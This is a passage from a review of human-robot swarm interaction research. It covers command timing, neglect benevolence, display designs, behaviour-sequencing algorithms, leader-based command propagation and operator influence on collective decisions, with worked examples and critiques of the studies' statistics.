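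When the map was wrong, the eight-beacon group did better. They used their extra beacons to explore and to check the map, which was harder for the one-beacon group. None of the three differences between these two groups is statistically significant by itself, but the effect of the interface depended significantly on the quality of the information (p = .024).

Both groups also did much better than the swarm alone, which chose the best site in 34% of simulations. Leaving this swarm alone for the whole mission would have been worse than interfering too often. However, the experiment varied only how many beacons people could use and did not test when they should place them.

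### Learning when to change formation

Nagavalli and colleagues wrote in 2014 that human operators are limited in their ability to estimate the best time for a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested this directly. Participants watched a swarm move from a random starting arrangement towards one formation. They then had to give a single signal that sent it to a different formation, timed so that it would get there as soon as possible.

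This tests timing much more cleanly than the target search does. The operator has no command to choose, nothing to look for and no delay to cope with, so only the timing can go wrong. The researchers could also calculate the optimal input time and measure how far each person was from it, whereas Walker and colleagues in 2012 could only compare one condition with another.

The task is harder than it sounds because a swarm that is changing formation can look disordered to the operator until the new shape is almost complete. People easily see a flock as a single thing because its members move together, a cue that psychologists call common fate. Sycara points out that a swarm gives few cues of this kind while it changes formation. When robots rearrange themselves from a circle into a letter S, for example, each heads for its own place.

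The researchers' solution was to make the consensus variables visible. In a formation, these are the robots' displacements from their assigned places. If robot $i$ is at position $p_i$ and its place is $d_i$, its consensus variable is

$$z_i = p_i - d_i$$

and the formation is complete when every robot has the same $z_i$. Suppose that three robots on a line should end up 2 metres apart, with assigned places at 0, 2 and 4. They are now at 5, 6 and 9 metres. Those positions don't tell an observer much, but subtracting the assigned places gives 5, 4 and 5, so two of the robots agree and the middle one is a metre behind. With dozens of robots on a floor, a plot of these values turns a confusing rearrangement into a cloud of dots that shrinks to a point.

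To judge timing, operators would find the plot for the new formation useful while the swarm is still following the old order. The cloud would shrink as the swarm passed close to the new shape and then spread out again, even if the shape was not visible in the robots themselves. Sycara describes the aim as helping people recognise the closest point between the two paths. Nagavalli and colleagues found that displays that make consensus variables easy to perceive can improve performance.

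They also found that people can learn to approximate the optimal timing, which according to Walker happened over the course of the experiment. This is the best evidence that operators can acquire a sense of when to act, and it contradicts the idea that swarm dynamics are too strange for people to learn.

The abstract of the 2015 paper gives neither the number of participants nor the size of their errors, so it is hard to know how good the approximation was. But *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, a later paper by Li, Nam and colleagues, reports that the participants' responses "almost always precede the optimal time". Three people worked on both papers, which gives the remark some credibility.

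How much time an operator loses by sending a command too early depends on the situation. In the corridor example, where the swarm passes straight through its new goal, waiting for half the best delay saves less than half a minute, or about 15% of what was possible. Even waiting for 90% of that delay saves only a little over half of the possible time. If the new goal is 2 metres to one side of the path, though, waiting for half the best delay saves 12 of the roughly 21 seconds possible. An operator who is always somewhat early might therefore do almost as well as the algorithm in one task and lose most of the benefit in another.

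It isn't clear why people were early. Slow reactions would make them late. If the circle rule applies here, waiting until the swarm looked most like the new formation would also make them late, because the rule puts the best moment slightly before that point. People may have been impatient, or they may have been cautious because waiting too long can be worse than not waiting at all.

These explanations have different remedies. Impatient operators might improve if the interface briefly delayed their commands, but the same delay would remove a safety margin that cautious operators had chosen deliberately.

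### When the operator cannot see the whole swarm

Participants in the target search and the formation task could see all the robots. Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, studied operators who could not. The 25 simulated robots had ten minutes to gather into one cluster in an arena of 4 by 3 metres. Two walls divided the arena into three areas joined only at the ends, so the robots tended to get stuck in separate clusters.

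The operator could connect to one randomly selected robot at a time, look through its camera or read its other sensors, and drive it. The operator could also switch that robot and its connected neighbours between gathering, following one another, and standing still to be counted. Most participants were given a ten-minute presentation and no practice. Three had an hour of training, and another three were experts from the team that developed the system.

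| Operators | Number | Average wait before first action (s) | Robots in largest cluster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no overview | 19 | 5.6 | 45–53 |
| Untrained, with overview (first trial) | 16 | 11.5 | 90 |
| The same people without it (later trials) | 16 | 3.4 | 49–59 |
| Trained | 3 | 11.5 | 57–69 |
| Experts | 3 | 43.0 | 76–99 |

With no operator, the largest cluster contained 42% of the robots. Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues suggest that the trained and expert operators had learned to exploit neglect benevolence. By waiting at the start, these operators let the robots form small local clusters, which are easier to lead around a wall than scattered robots.

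This is plausible for the experts but much less convincing for the trained group, because they waited no longer than untrained people watching the overview, and their results fell from 69% to 57% over the three trials. Each of these groups had only three people, and the researchers report no statistical test of the waiting times.

The experts also differed from everyone else in so many ways that they might have done just as well if they had started at once. They had helped to build the system and had practised for hours. They spent more of their time reading sensors than the untrained operators did, and less of it driving robots.

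It is also unclear whether 43 seconds was long enough for the clusters to form. In the paper's pictures of one expert's trial, three clusters are visible after four minutes, and the operator is moving one of them half a minute later. If clusters usually take anything like that long to form, most experts began long before the swarm had settled.

The sixteen people who had the overview in their first trial waited 11.5 seconds when they could watch the whole swarm, but only 3.4 seconds once they had lost the view, which was less than the people who had never had it. Seeing the swarm settle once did not teach them to wait for it. Participants in the 2015 experiment did learn, and they could see the whole swarm as they timed their commands. Feedback may explain the difference, since an operator who can see only one robot cannot tell when a command sent too early has stopped a cluster from forming.

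The researchers also tried sending random commands, in the same proportions as a typical participant used. This did slightly better than leaving the swarm alone, though the results varied more, and untrained people without the overview did not do significantly better than the random commands. The swarm was settling into several clusters when the mission required one. Disturbing a swarm does little harm when it is settling into the wrong state, so an operator who waits needs some reason to think that the swarm is improving.

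### Testing waiting by itself

No experiment appears to have given operators the same task, view and commands while making some of them wait longer than others. One would be easy to build. In a search like the one from 2012, the interface could lock the heading control after each new heading for 0, 10, 20 or 40 seconds, chosen at random, while the operator kept a live picture of the swarm. If neglect benevolence matters for the search, operators should find more targets with some of the longer locks than with none, but fewer again once the lock is so long that the swarm drives off in the wrong direction.

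It would need many more participants, however. If the 2012 p-values come from paired t-tests, the difference between one person's scores in two conditions had a standard deviation of about six targets. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 70 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of two targets, and about 280 people for a benefit of one target. The 2012 experiment had 21 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from waiting. Its results therefore aren't good evidence either that waiting helps the search or that it doesn't.

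Simulation limits these findings in ways a larger sample would not fix. The researchers decide how badly the simulated robots misread an order, how far they can sense and how often they average, and these choices largely determine how long the swarm takes to settle. Such a study can show that waiting helps under stated conditions and that people can learn to do it, but not how many seconds the operator of a real swarm should wait. The participants were mostly beginners with a few minutes of training, and a professional operator might have a far better sense of timing.

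The range of tasks is narrow too. *On the Timing of Operator Commands for the Navigation of a Robot Swarm* (Ma, Lai and Ren, 2018) extended the question to navigation, where the terrain can set a deadline, as the cliff does in the four-robot example.

Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues warn that their simulation simplifies the dynamics of real robots, and they planned to repeat the work with physical ones. The 2014 TurtleBot demonstration did use physical robots, but software chose when to switch formations, so it did not test human judgement. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2012 or 2015 experiments, or a study measuring what people gain by waiting before they command a swarm of real robots.

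## Displays, planning tools and control designs that help with timing

An operator who cannot tell whether a swarm has settled is unlikely to time the next command well. Participants in the 2015 formation experiment usually acted too soon, even though they could see every robot. Better displays, software that plans the commands, or swarms designed to be less affected by mistimed commands might help. Researchers have tested all three approaches with human operators, with mixed results.

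### Recognising what a swarm is doing

Walker first tested whether people can tell one swarm behaviour from another. He recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them 24 videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In six videos, all the robots moved at random. The other 18 showed rendezvous, flocking or dispersion, but some robots ignored their neighbours and moved at random. For each person and behaviour, the share of these robots started at 50%, rose halfway to 100% after a correct answer and fell halfway back to 50% after a wrong one.

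On average, people still gave a correct answer with up to 85% of the robots acting at random, which left only about 300 following the rules. Lucky guesses may have raised that figure a little. Rendezvous was the easiest to recognise. Several people said they unfocused their eyes and looked for a pattern in the whole group.

People who watched for longer before answering recognised flocking through more noise (p < .001), but there was no such relation for dispersion. Walker attributes the flocking result to the time a flock takes to reach a common heading. An operator who glances at a flock just after a command may therefore see too little to judge it.

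People did worst on the videos that showed no behaviour, only random movement. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each real behaviour started with an easy video and the random ones were never easy. Still, an operator who sees order in random movement could easily decide that a scattered swarm is settling. The main results, published in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), concern which behaviour a swarm is running, but a flock can be recognisable long before its members agree on a heading.

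### Predicting where it will end up

Timing depends more directly on prediction. In Walker's second experiment, 26 people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew on a touch screen the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. They could redraw it as often as they liked. The score was the area shared by the drawn outline $H_u$ and the real one $H_r$, divided by the area that the two covered together:

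$$A = \frac{|H_u \cap H_r|}{|H_u \cup H_r|}$$

| Behaviour | Accuracy, all predictions | Accuracy, first 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Rendezvous | 43.1% | 34.4% |
| Flocking | 40.0% | 25.4% |

Dispersion probably scored best partly because it covers the most ground. A predicted square that is the right size but 2.5 metres too far to one side scores 60% if it is 10 metres across and 33% if it is 5 metres across. The lower scores for early predictions are more informative, because an operator deciding whether to let a flock settle has to judge early where it will go, and people could hardly tell until its headings had begun to align.

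The experiment also compared four displays. The numbers sent per update follow from Walker's description of each display.

| Display | What people saw | Numbers sent per update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Every robot's position and heading | 768 | 50.5% |
| Centre and ellipses | The swarm's centre, an ellipse around all of it and another around the middle half | 34 | 51.2% |
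| Edge leaders | Up to eight robots on the perimeter | 16 | 45.5% |
| Scattered leaders | Robots spread through the swarm | Varies | 46.9% |

Participants predicted equally accurately with the ellipses, which needed less than a twentieth of the data, though they still preferred to see every robot. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, report the same finding. A radio link too slow to carry every robot's position might therefore carry enough for an operator to judge the swarm's shape. Among predictions from the first 15 seconds, however, the four displays did not differ significantly overall (p = .436). The better displays seem to have helped most when the swarm was already partway to its final shape.

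In a third experiment, 21 people steered a flock of 256 robots around obstacles to a goal 80 metres away. They could change the flock's heading or switch it to a slower, more compact mode. People took significantly longer with the edge leaders display than with any other. Times with the other three displays did not differ significantly. The ellipse display did not show headings, and people misjudged the flock's direction more with it than with full information, but they reached the goal about as quickly.

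Trials tended to be faster when participants estimated the swarm's position and heading well, but the correlation was very weak ($r^2 = 0.05$). An operator can know where a swarm is without knowing when to redirect it. The simulation also froze three times per trial while participants drew their estimates, which gave them extra time to think that operators would not have on a mission. Walker measured how long the swarm took to arrive, not whether people sent commands at good moments.

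The most useful display for timing probably depends on the behaviour. During rendezvous, the ellipses shrink and then stop, which clearly shows that the swarm has settled. A flock's ellipses can keep the same shape while the headings inside them still differ, so an operator would also need a measure of agreement. The plots of consensus variables in the 2015 experiment provided such a measure for formations.

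### Detecting settling automatically

Software could also detect when the swarm has settled. *SyncSBC* (2026) trains a model that lets each robot estimate, from what it senses locally, whether the whole swarm has converged to a stable behaviour, and to which one. A longer window of observations makes the behaviour easier to identify but delays the answer. An operator who plans to send a command as soon as the swarm settles would have to wait for this delay as well as the settling time.

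Forecasting when a swarm will converge would avoid some of the delay. *Learning Collective Dynamics of Multi-Agent Systems using Event-based Vision* (2024) uses a model to predict a flock's convergence time, the moment from which most of its members move in the same direction, and scores the model on how soon its forecast becomes accurate. With a reliable forecast, an operator could attend to another sub-swarm and return when the first was ready.

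Neither a detector nor a forecast of this kind can replace the operator's judgement about the mission, because a swarm can settle into the wrong state. A perfect detector would report that the four robots in the earlier example had converged, even though they were 18 degrees off course.

Operators can also receive warnings by touch. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) used forces on the operator's hand to convey how well connected a team of flying robots was. In a test with 20 people, the feedback brought an overall benefit, and participants found it significantly more intuitive when they were steering the team's centre. Such feedback could help operators time their commands, because weak connectivity is a reason to hold back a command that might split the swarm.

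Some missions need displays that help operators intervene early. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to use a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots to a target. The robots could not detect hazards such as a spreading fire. Messages on the tablet told the operator where a hazard was, and the operator tapped that part of the map to keep the robots out. An operator who waited for the swarm to settle could lose robots.

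The median loss was 7 of the 20 robots when the hazards moved, 4.5 when they spread from one point and 3.5 when they appeared here and there. Wattearachchi and colleagues conclude that the interface helped to limit losses, but they did not compare it with another interface or analyse how quickly people responded to the messages. It is therefore unclear whether slow responses explain the heavier losses from moving hazards.

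### Letting an algorithm choose the sequence

When a mission needs several behaviours in a row, the operator must decide when to make each switch. *Automated Sequencing of Swarm Behaviors for Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara, 2017) presents an algorithm that chooses the order of the behaviours. The operator supplies a library of behaviours, the times at which the swarm may switch, and a measure of performance such as distance travelled.

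The search resembles A\*, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network. It simulates every behaviour in the library for the first time slot, which gives a set of possible swarm states. For each state $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = g(x) + H(x)$$

where $g$ is the cost so far and $H$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. It then extends the sequence with the lowest $f$ by one more behaviour, and repeats this until the most promising sequence reaches the goal. In A\*, that sequence is the cheapest possible as long as $H$ never overestimates the remaining cost.

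Nagavalli and colleagues proved that their algorithm is complete (it finds a sequence if one exists) and optimal. A faster version accepts a sequence within a known bound of the optimal one.

These guarantees apply only to the switching times that the operator supplies. Suppose the operator of the corridor swarm lets it switch only at whole minutes. The algorithm would return a plan that waits one minute and takes 2.17 minutes in total. That plan is optimal among the permitted times, but if the swarm could switch at any time, it would finish in 0.89 minutes.

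Searching over durations as well as behaviour sequences quickly becomes impractical. Seven behaviours and five time slots give 16,807 possible sequences. If each slot could also have any of ten lengths, there would be about 1.7 billion.

The sequence of behaviours and their durations need to be chosen together. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of Nagavalli's thesis explains that, because of neglect benevolence, the best next behaviour depends on how long the last one has run. The thesis therefore restricts the library to behaviours based on consensus when the algorithm has to choose both. This is probably because standard formulas predict how such behaviours evolve, so the algorithm does not have to simulate every possible duration.

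The resulting method, which Nagavalli and two colleagues also published in 2017, takes a final goal and an unordered set of intermediate goals. It returns a schedule of behaviours and durations meant to reach them all in the shortest time. The durations are locally optimal, so no small change to them would save time, but a large one might. For example, a swarm on a curved path could pass near its new goal twice, and the algorithm might choose the worse of the two moments. Given the durations, the order of the goals is within a known bound of the best order.

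*Sequencing of multi-robot behaviors using reinforcement learning* describes software that learns which behaviour should come next. The robots switch automatically once the current behaviour reaches a set level of performance. The method worked on wheeled robots that protected a convoy and moved objects.

This rule makes sense when each step prepares for the next, but it can waste time when the mission has changed. If the corridor swarm had to reach 10 metres before turning back to 6, it would take 8.3 minutes, about twice as long as with an immediate command.

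### Why operators ignored the planner

In 2018 Li and colleagues tested the sequencing algorithm with 21 people. Participants wrote a list of behaviours and durations in advance to move ten simulated robots around obstacles to a goal. They had four minutes for each of 12 test maps, and once they had a solution they could use the remaining time to shorten the robots' paths. Ten people worked alone, and the other eleven could ask the algorithm to choose the behaviours.

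The algorithm left the timing decision to people, who still had to enter the durations themselves. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether software can help operators time their commands.

| | Aid available | No aid |
|---|---|---|
| Total path length | 1,013 | 1,057 |
| Time to completion (s) | 175.5 | 183.5 |
| Maps completed | 74.2% | 76.6% |
| Usability score | 67.3 | 75.2 |

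None of these differences is statistically significant, though the usability difference comes close (p = .074). With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. If the paper's error figures are standard errors, which fits its p-value, the data are consistent with anything from the aid shortening paths by about 15% to lengthening them by about 7%. The unaided group had seen the algorithm's best sequence after each training map, which may have taught them some of what the aid could do.

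The paper also gives a "completion rate" of 25.8% with the aid and 23.3% without it, which conflicts with the share of maps completed. These figures exactly match 34 failures in 132 trials and 28 in 120, so Li and colleagues seem to have mislabelled the failure rate. This matters because they cite the "poor completion rate" as a sign that planning a whole sequence in advance is inefficient. No participant switched behaviours as the swarm moved, so the experiment did not test their other conclusion, that planning ahead is harder than switching live, though it may be true.

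People who had the aid used it for an average of only 25.3% of their sequences, partly for good reasons. If they entered durations too short for the robots to reach the goal, the algorithm brought the swarm as close to the goal as it could in a straight line, often behind an obstacle that it seemed to the user to have ignored. The algorithm could take up to 8 seconds to answer, and on easy maps people found nearly the same route without the aid.

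The aid could help most on hard maps, but only if people knew how to use it. Few participants worked out a good approach, which was to choose the first few behaviours by hand to set the general direction, then let the algorithm complete the sequence.

Li and colleagues then compared only the trials in which people used the aid with unaided trials, leaving out those that ended without a solution. People found their first solution in 138.5 seconds with the aid and 157.9 without it (p = .063), and needed fewer attempts with it. This is weak evidence for the aid. Participants decided when to use it, so they may have chosen maps where it was likely to work. Leaving out the failures also removes any trials that failed because the aid misled someone. The tests also appear to treat each trial as independent, although each person contributed up to twelve, which makes chance differences look more convincing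 than they are.

Frequent users also found shorter paths than everyone else. They may have learned to work well with the algorithm, as the paper suggests, or they may have been better at the task. An experiment could separate these explanations by training a random half of the participants in the approach that worked.

### Limiting the harm of a badly timed command

Designers can also protect a swarm by limiting its operator's influence. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) argue that an operator with complete control becomes a single point of failure, which undermines the main strength of a swarm. They propose that the swarm's members treat commands as extra information and weigh them against their own findings.

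One design for a honeybee-like swarm lets the operator place beacons that either attract or repel exploring robots. Each robot has some chance of ignoring a beacon. The beacons also expire, and the operator has to wait through a "cooldown" period before placing another. A badly timed beacon therefore affects only part of the swarm, and only for a while. If the operator is distracted or loses contact, the swarm goes back to its own rules.

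The cooldown makes operators wait between commands even when waiting doesn't help, so it could delay an urgent correction. The design also includes a more flexible control. An operator who thinks the swarm is settling on a site too quickly can slow the robots' transitions between activities such as exploring and recruiting, which gives the operator more time to decide whether to intervene.

The hub also predicts when each exploring robot should return. If several that left in the same direction do not return, the interface warns the operator of a probable danger there. Crandall and colleagues presented this as a preliminary design and had not yet tested it with users.

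Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall extended the idea in the 2019 beacon experiment. In simulations before the experiment, they gave an operator good information about the best site but none about the traps around it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weaker beacon, which affected only exploring robots, and at least 80% with the stronger one.

Ashcraft and colleagues then wrote software to limit how many robots responded to the stronger beacon. It let only one to five robots leave the hub in a given direction in response to a beacon, depending on the beacon's distance, until robots on that route returned. They tested the software with two simulated operators before giving it to a third of their participants. One simulated operator relied on its original map throughout, and the other updated its map as robots reported back.

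| Trials in which the swarm chose the best site | Up to eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated operator, never updates its map | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 47 of 90 |
| Simulated operator, updates its map | 41 of 90 | 38 of 90 | 57 of 90 |
| Human participants | 25 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 18 of 36 |

The cap gave the best results with both simulated operators and the worst with people. The overall differences between the three human groups were not significant (p = .29), so the cap may have done no harm, but it did not produce the benefit that the simulations predicted.

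One reason is that the swarm sometimes got stuck between two sites of similar quality, and people did not have enough influence under the cap to break the tie. The swarm failed to choose any site in 6 of 36 trials with the cap, compared with 1 of 36 when people had one beacon and no cap. The simulated operators also did much worse than real people when the map was wrong and there was no cap, so the software mostly protected the swarm from a stubbornness that the participants did not have.

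A fixed cap also doesn't adjust for timing. Early on, limiting a beacon lets robots find sites that the operator doesn't know about. Later, when two good sites are tied, the same limit prevents the operator from ending a needless delay. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that influence should change with feedback from the swarm and the operator, and their software was a first attempt at this. They also suggest letting the operator make the final choice, because participants seemed to spend most of each trial getting the swarm to settle.

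Participants in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* asked for something similar. They wanted the helper robot to usually handle the detailed movements, but they also wanted to drive it themselves when the swarm split or scattered. An override like this keeps the protection for routine commands and lets the operator take direct control in an emergency.

### Making commands spread faster

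Part of the delay after a command comes from how it spreads through the swarm. *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014) compared two designs in which an operator steers a leader robot. In "flooding", the other robots recognise the leader and copy its speed and direction, or copy a neighbour that has already done so. In "consensus", robots average their neighbours' motion as usual, and the leader counts the same as any other robot.

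Suppose the four robots in the earlier line are all heading north, and the operator turns robot 1 east and holds it there. At two seconds per round, flooding turns the whole line east in three rounds, or 6 seconds. With consensus, robot 4 takes 57 rounds, or almost two minutes, to come within a degree of east, because each robot's other neighbours keep pulling its heading back towards north.

As the line gets longer, the time grows with the number of robots under flooding and roughly with the square of that number under consensus. This helps explain the gap between 20 and 4,000 iterations in Sycara's example. Her slides do not give the swarm's size or layout, so the 200-fold difference may not be typical.

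With human operators, flooding was significantly better at moving the swarm between goal points. Its main weakness is probably noise, because a robot that misreads its neighbour's heading passes the error to the next robot. If each reading has a random error of 5 degrees, the errors typically add up to about 22 degrees after twenty robots. Averaging over several neighbours cancels some of this error.

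The experiments only partly confirm that weakness. In simulation, Amraii and colleagues found that consensus tolerated noise slightly better, but in tests with human operators, sensing errors reduced performance equally under both methods. Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014), in *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents*, found that errors affected flooding more when a swarm had several leaders. Errors also caused more trouble when the leaders were further apart, but flooding still gave better results overall.

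Flooding more consistently reduces cohesion. Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2013) found in *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* that consensus kept the swarm better connected and had some advantages at low speeds. In Sycara's results, swarms under flooding with sensing errors spread out significantly more. A command that arrives quickly may therefore leave the swarm closer to splitting, and the operator may have to wait before sending the next one anyway.

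Adding leaders can shorten the distance a command has to travel through a swarm. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders*, Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014) had the swarm choose its own leaders and varied the maximum number of links between any robot and a leader. Operators reached many more goals when every robot had a leader as a direct neighbour than when some were two links away. Raising the maximum from two links to three made no significant difference, so adding leaders may bring little benefit unless every robot ends up next to one.

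Commands that spread quickly also leave less time to correct a mistake. When the operator of the four-robot line realises after three rounds that east was wrong, every robot has already turned fully if the command was flooded, whereas with an unmarked leader the other three have turned by only 47, 17 and 5 degrees.

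## Models and experiments that favour early intervention

Waiting helps only if the swarm is moving closer to what the operator wants. When a robot is broken, or the swarm is about to settle on a bad choice, waiting can make the correction larger. Waiting can do harm even if the swarm is settling normally, because an operator watching one group is not looking after the others.

### Robots that stay broken

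The most direct evidence about prompt repairs comes from two experiments with independent robots, which Lewis, Chien and colleagues describe in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Participants searched a simulated office building for victims, using robots that followed set routes. Sometimes a robot failed and stayed where it was until the operator selected it and drove it to the next point on its route.

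In the first experiment, 30 people each did three 15-minute searches with six robots. In one search, they had no alarms and had to spot failed robots themselves. In another, a panel showed every failure. In the third, the panel showed failures one at a time, in the order they occurred, and hid the next one until the operator had dealt with the current one.

| Total delay per search (s) | No alarms | All alarms shown | One alarm at a time |
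|---|---|---|---|
| From a failure to selecting that robot | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 |
| From a victim's appearance on camera to selecting that robot | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 |

Without alarms, six robots working for 15 minutes spent about 22% of their combined time broken and unattended. Showing operators all the alarms reduced this to 17% (p = .021), but they did not find more victims or cover more ground.

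In the second experiment, another 30 people worked with eight robots that could fail in four ways, some much slower to fix than others. One version of the panel always showed the quickest repair first. This rule, called shortest job first, completes the most jobs in a simple queue.

| Average per search | All alarms shown | First come, first served | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
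| Victims seen on camera but not marked | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Again, the number of victims found did not differ. People who saw all the alarms repaired the most robots but also missed the most victims, so the repaired robots probably showed them more victims than they had time to mark. Prompt repairs help less when the operator's attention limits the search.

*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) concludes that software can effectively choose the next repair, because shortest job first statistically matched the best condition on every measure except missed victims. Lewis and colleagues, however, stress that shortest job first should have beaten the open panel and did not.

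Perhaps the software was sending people back and forth between distant robots, so they had to reorient themselves each time. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*. They found that the distance between successive robots did not differ significantly between the software's choices and the operators'. People may switch tasks better when they choose the moment themselves. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* also concludes that it is not enough to compute where operators should look and dictate it to them.

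These robots differ from a swarm because a stopped one loses only its own part of the search, and an operator can drive it free without disturbing the others. In a swarm, neighbours may cover for a stopped robot, but one that keeps moving wrongly can cause the others to move wrongly too.

If robot 1's steering jams in the earlier line of four robots, it keeps heading east while the other three start out north. After a one-off compass error, the line settled at 18 degrees east of north. A jammed robot never adjusts its heading to match its neighbours, so the whole line gradually turns east. If the operator repairs robot 1 and points it north after three rounds, the line settles at 20 degrees. If the operator does this only after fourteen rounds, the time the line normally needs to settle, the line settles at 51 degrees.

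An operator could accept this evidence and still delay orders to the whole swarm. The other robots can keep averaging while one is repaired or switched off, so the operator can fix the fault at once and wait before giving a new heading. A robot that looks faulty may also be working properly. In the 2012 target search, some robots set off in the wrong direction after each order until averaging corrected them. The case for intervening quickly is much stronger once the robot or a diagnostic program has confirmed the fault.

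### Choices that are hard to reverse

When a honeybee colony needs a new nest, scouts return from possible sites and recruit others to visit them. A site with more supporters gains new ones faster, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. Once support reaches a threshold, called a quorum, the colony stops comparing sites and prepares to move.

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) used this process in simulated groups of 200 drones. Each drone starts uncommitted and may come to favour a site after exploring or being recruited by another drone at the group's hub. When 30% of the group favour the same site, they commit to it, and drones that meet committed ones commit as well. At 50%, the group moves its hub there.

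The operator can tell a group to investigate a site, which turns ten uncommitted drones into supporters. An "abandon" command makes a site's supporters uncommitted again. A "decide" command ends the search and sends the group to a site if at least 30% of the group already supports it.

Early commands have more effect because of recruitment. Suppose two sites have ten supporters each and attract new recruits in proportion to their support, regardless of quality. One command to investigate the better site doubles its support to 20 and raises its share of new recruits from 50% to 67%. If the worse site already has 50 supporters, the same command raises the better site's share only from 17% to 29%.

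After the quorum, fewer uncommitted drones are left to redirect. Once the hub has moved, the drones search within 500 metres of its new location, which may put the better site out of range. Roundtree and colleagues did not measure how much these effects hinder reversing a choice.

The experiment measured whether operators helped. Each operator supervised four groups of drones, and each group had to choose and move to the best site twice. Twenty-eight operators saw every drone, and another 28 saw only a summary icon for each group.

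| | Every drone shown | Summary icons |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per decision, with operator | 4.32 | 3.97 |
| Minutes per decision, no operator | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| Best site chosen, with operator | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Best site chosen, no operator | 73.7% | 74.6% |

Operators made the decisions faster with either display, and the icons came with a large gain in accuracy. The gain of 1.3 percentage points with the display that showed every drone is less convincing. Roundtree and colleagues report it as highly significant, but they seem to have compared single decisions, scored 0 or 100, with averages over several simulated decisions. That could produce a significant result without a real improvement.

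On average, operators sent the "decide" command about 40 seconds after a group had committed. The interface would have rejected it before the quorum. The command probably saved the time that support would have taken to grow from 30% to 50%. The gain in accuracy more likely came from the other two commands, but the study does not report when operators gave those. The study therefore shows that a person can improve a collective choice, but not that earlier commands improve it more.

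Faster decisions were also slightly more likely to be right, although the paper's discussion states the opposite. This is weak evidence for acting quickly, since difficult choices take longer and are more often wrong.

Acting early also requires knowing which site is better. Operators abandoned the best site 32% of the time when they saw every drone and 44% when they saw the icons. Some may have done so deliberately, because they had to keep two groups from moving to the same place. But an operator who rejects a good site early can commit the drones to a mistake they would have avoided on their own.

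The best time to influence the choice is therefore probably between the first reports and the quorum. The interface partly enforced this by not letting operators abandon a newly found site until at least two drones had evaluated it.

### Swarms that follow one another too closely

Strong links help a swarm reach agreement, but they can weaken its response to something only a few robots have detected. In *Excess of Social Behavior Reduces the Capacity to Respond to Perturbations*, Mateo, Kuan and Bouffanais (2015) simulated 2,048 agents that matched their neighbours' average heading while a predator chased them. Only agents close to the predator could detect it and flee, so the others had to pick up the change of direction from their neighbours.

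The average time between catches rose with the number of neighbours until each agent had about 20, when it was about 40% longer than for agents that did not interact. With more neighbours, it fell again, eventually to the level of the non-interacting agents.

The averaging rule explains why. An agent with four neighbours gives each heading, including its own, a weight of one fifth. With 40 neighbours, a single fleeing agent's heading has a weight of only 1/41. More links carry the warning further but weaken it at each step. The threshold of 20 depends on the model and its settings. In a different model used by Mateo and colleagues, agents changed state once more than half their neighbours had, and the change spread fastest with ten neighbours.

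They also analysed a network that follows a single leader. Suppose $k$ agents are linked to the leader, and each gives it a weight of $1/k$. If the leader changes direction quickly, the network's response, measured as a sum of squares, is proportional to

$$k \times \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{k}$$

so doubling the number of links halves the response. If the leader changes slowly, more links always help.

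Early commands could have an advantage when a swarm packs together as it settles. Robots that respond to everything within a fixed range would then gain neighbours, and the swarm might react less to one robot's warning, or to an operator steering one leader, than it would have earlier. This is an inference, because Mateo and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, not the time since the last command.

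Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied how much influence an operator needs to change a swarm's state. They use "span" for the number of robots the operator influences and "persistence" for how long the influence lasts. A smaller span usually requires more persistence, and if the span is too small, the swarm may never change state.

The simulated robots could circle in a ring or travel as a flock. In each trial, a constant command acted on between 10 and 100 robots for 200 seconds and then stopped. If the command acted on too few robots or was given too little weight, the swarm kept its old pattern. Some changes did not last after the command ended. Robots circling in a ring stretched out into a flock when the command pulled them towards a distant point, but they usually went back to circling.

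Eight people steered a flock of 100 robots onto new headings. The flock turned at about 3 degrees a second when they could influence 40 of the robots and 5 degrees a second when they could influence 70. A 60-degree turn would take about 20 seconds at the slower rate and 12 seconds at the faster one. An operator who can influence fewer robots has to start earlier to finish a turn on time.

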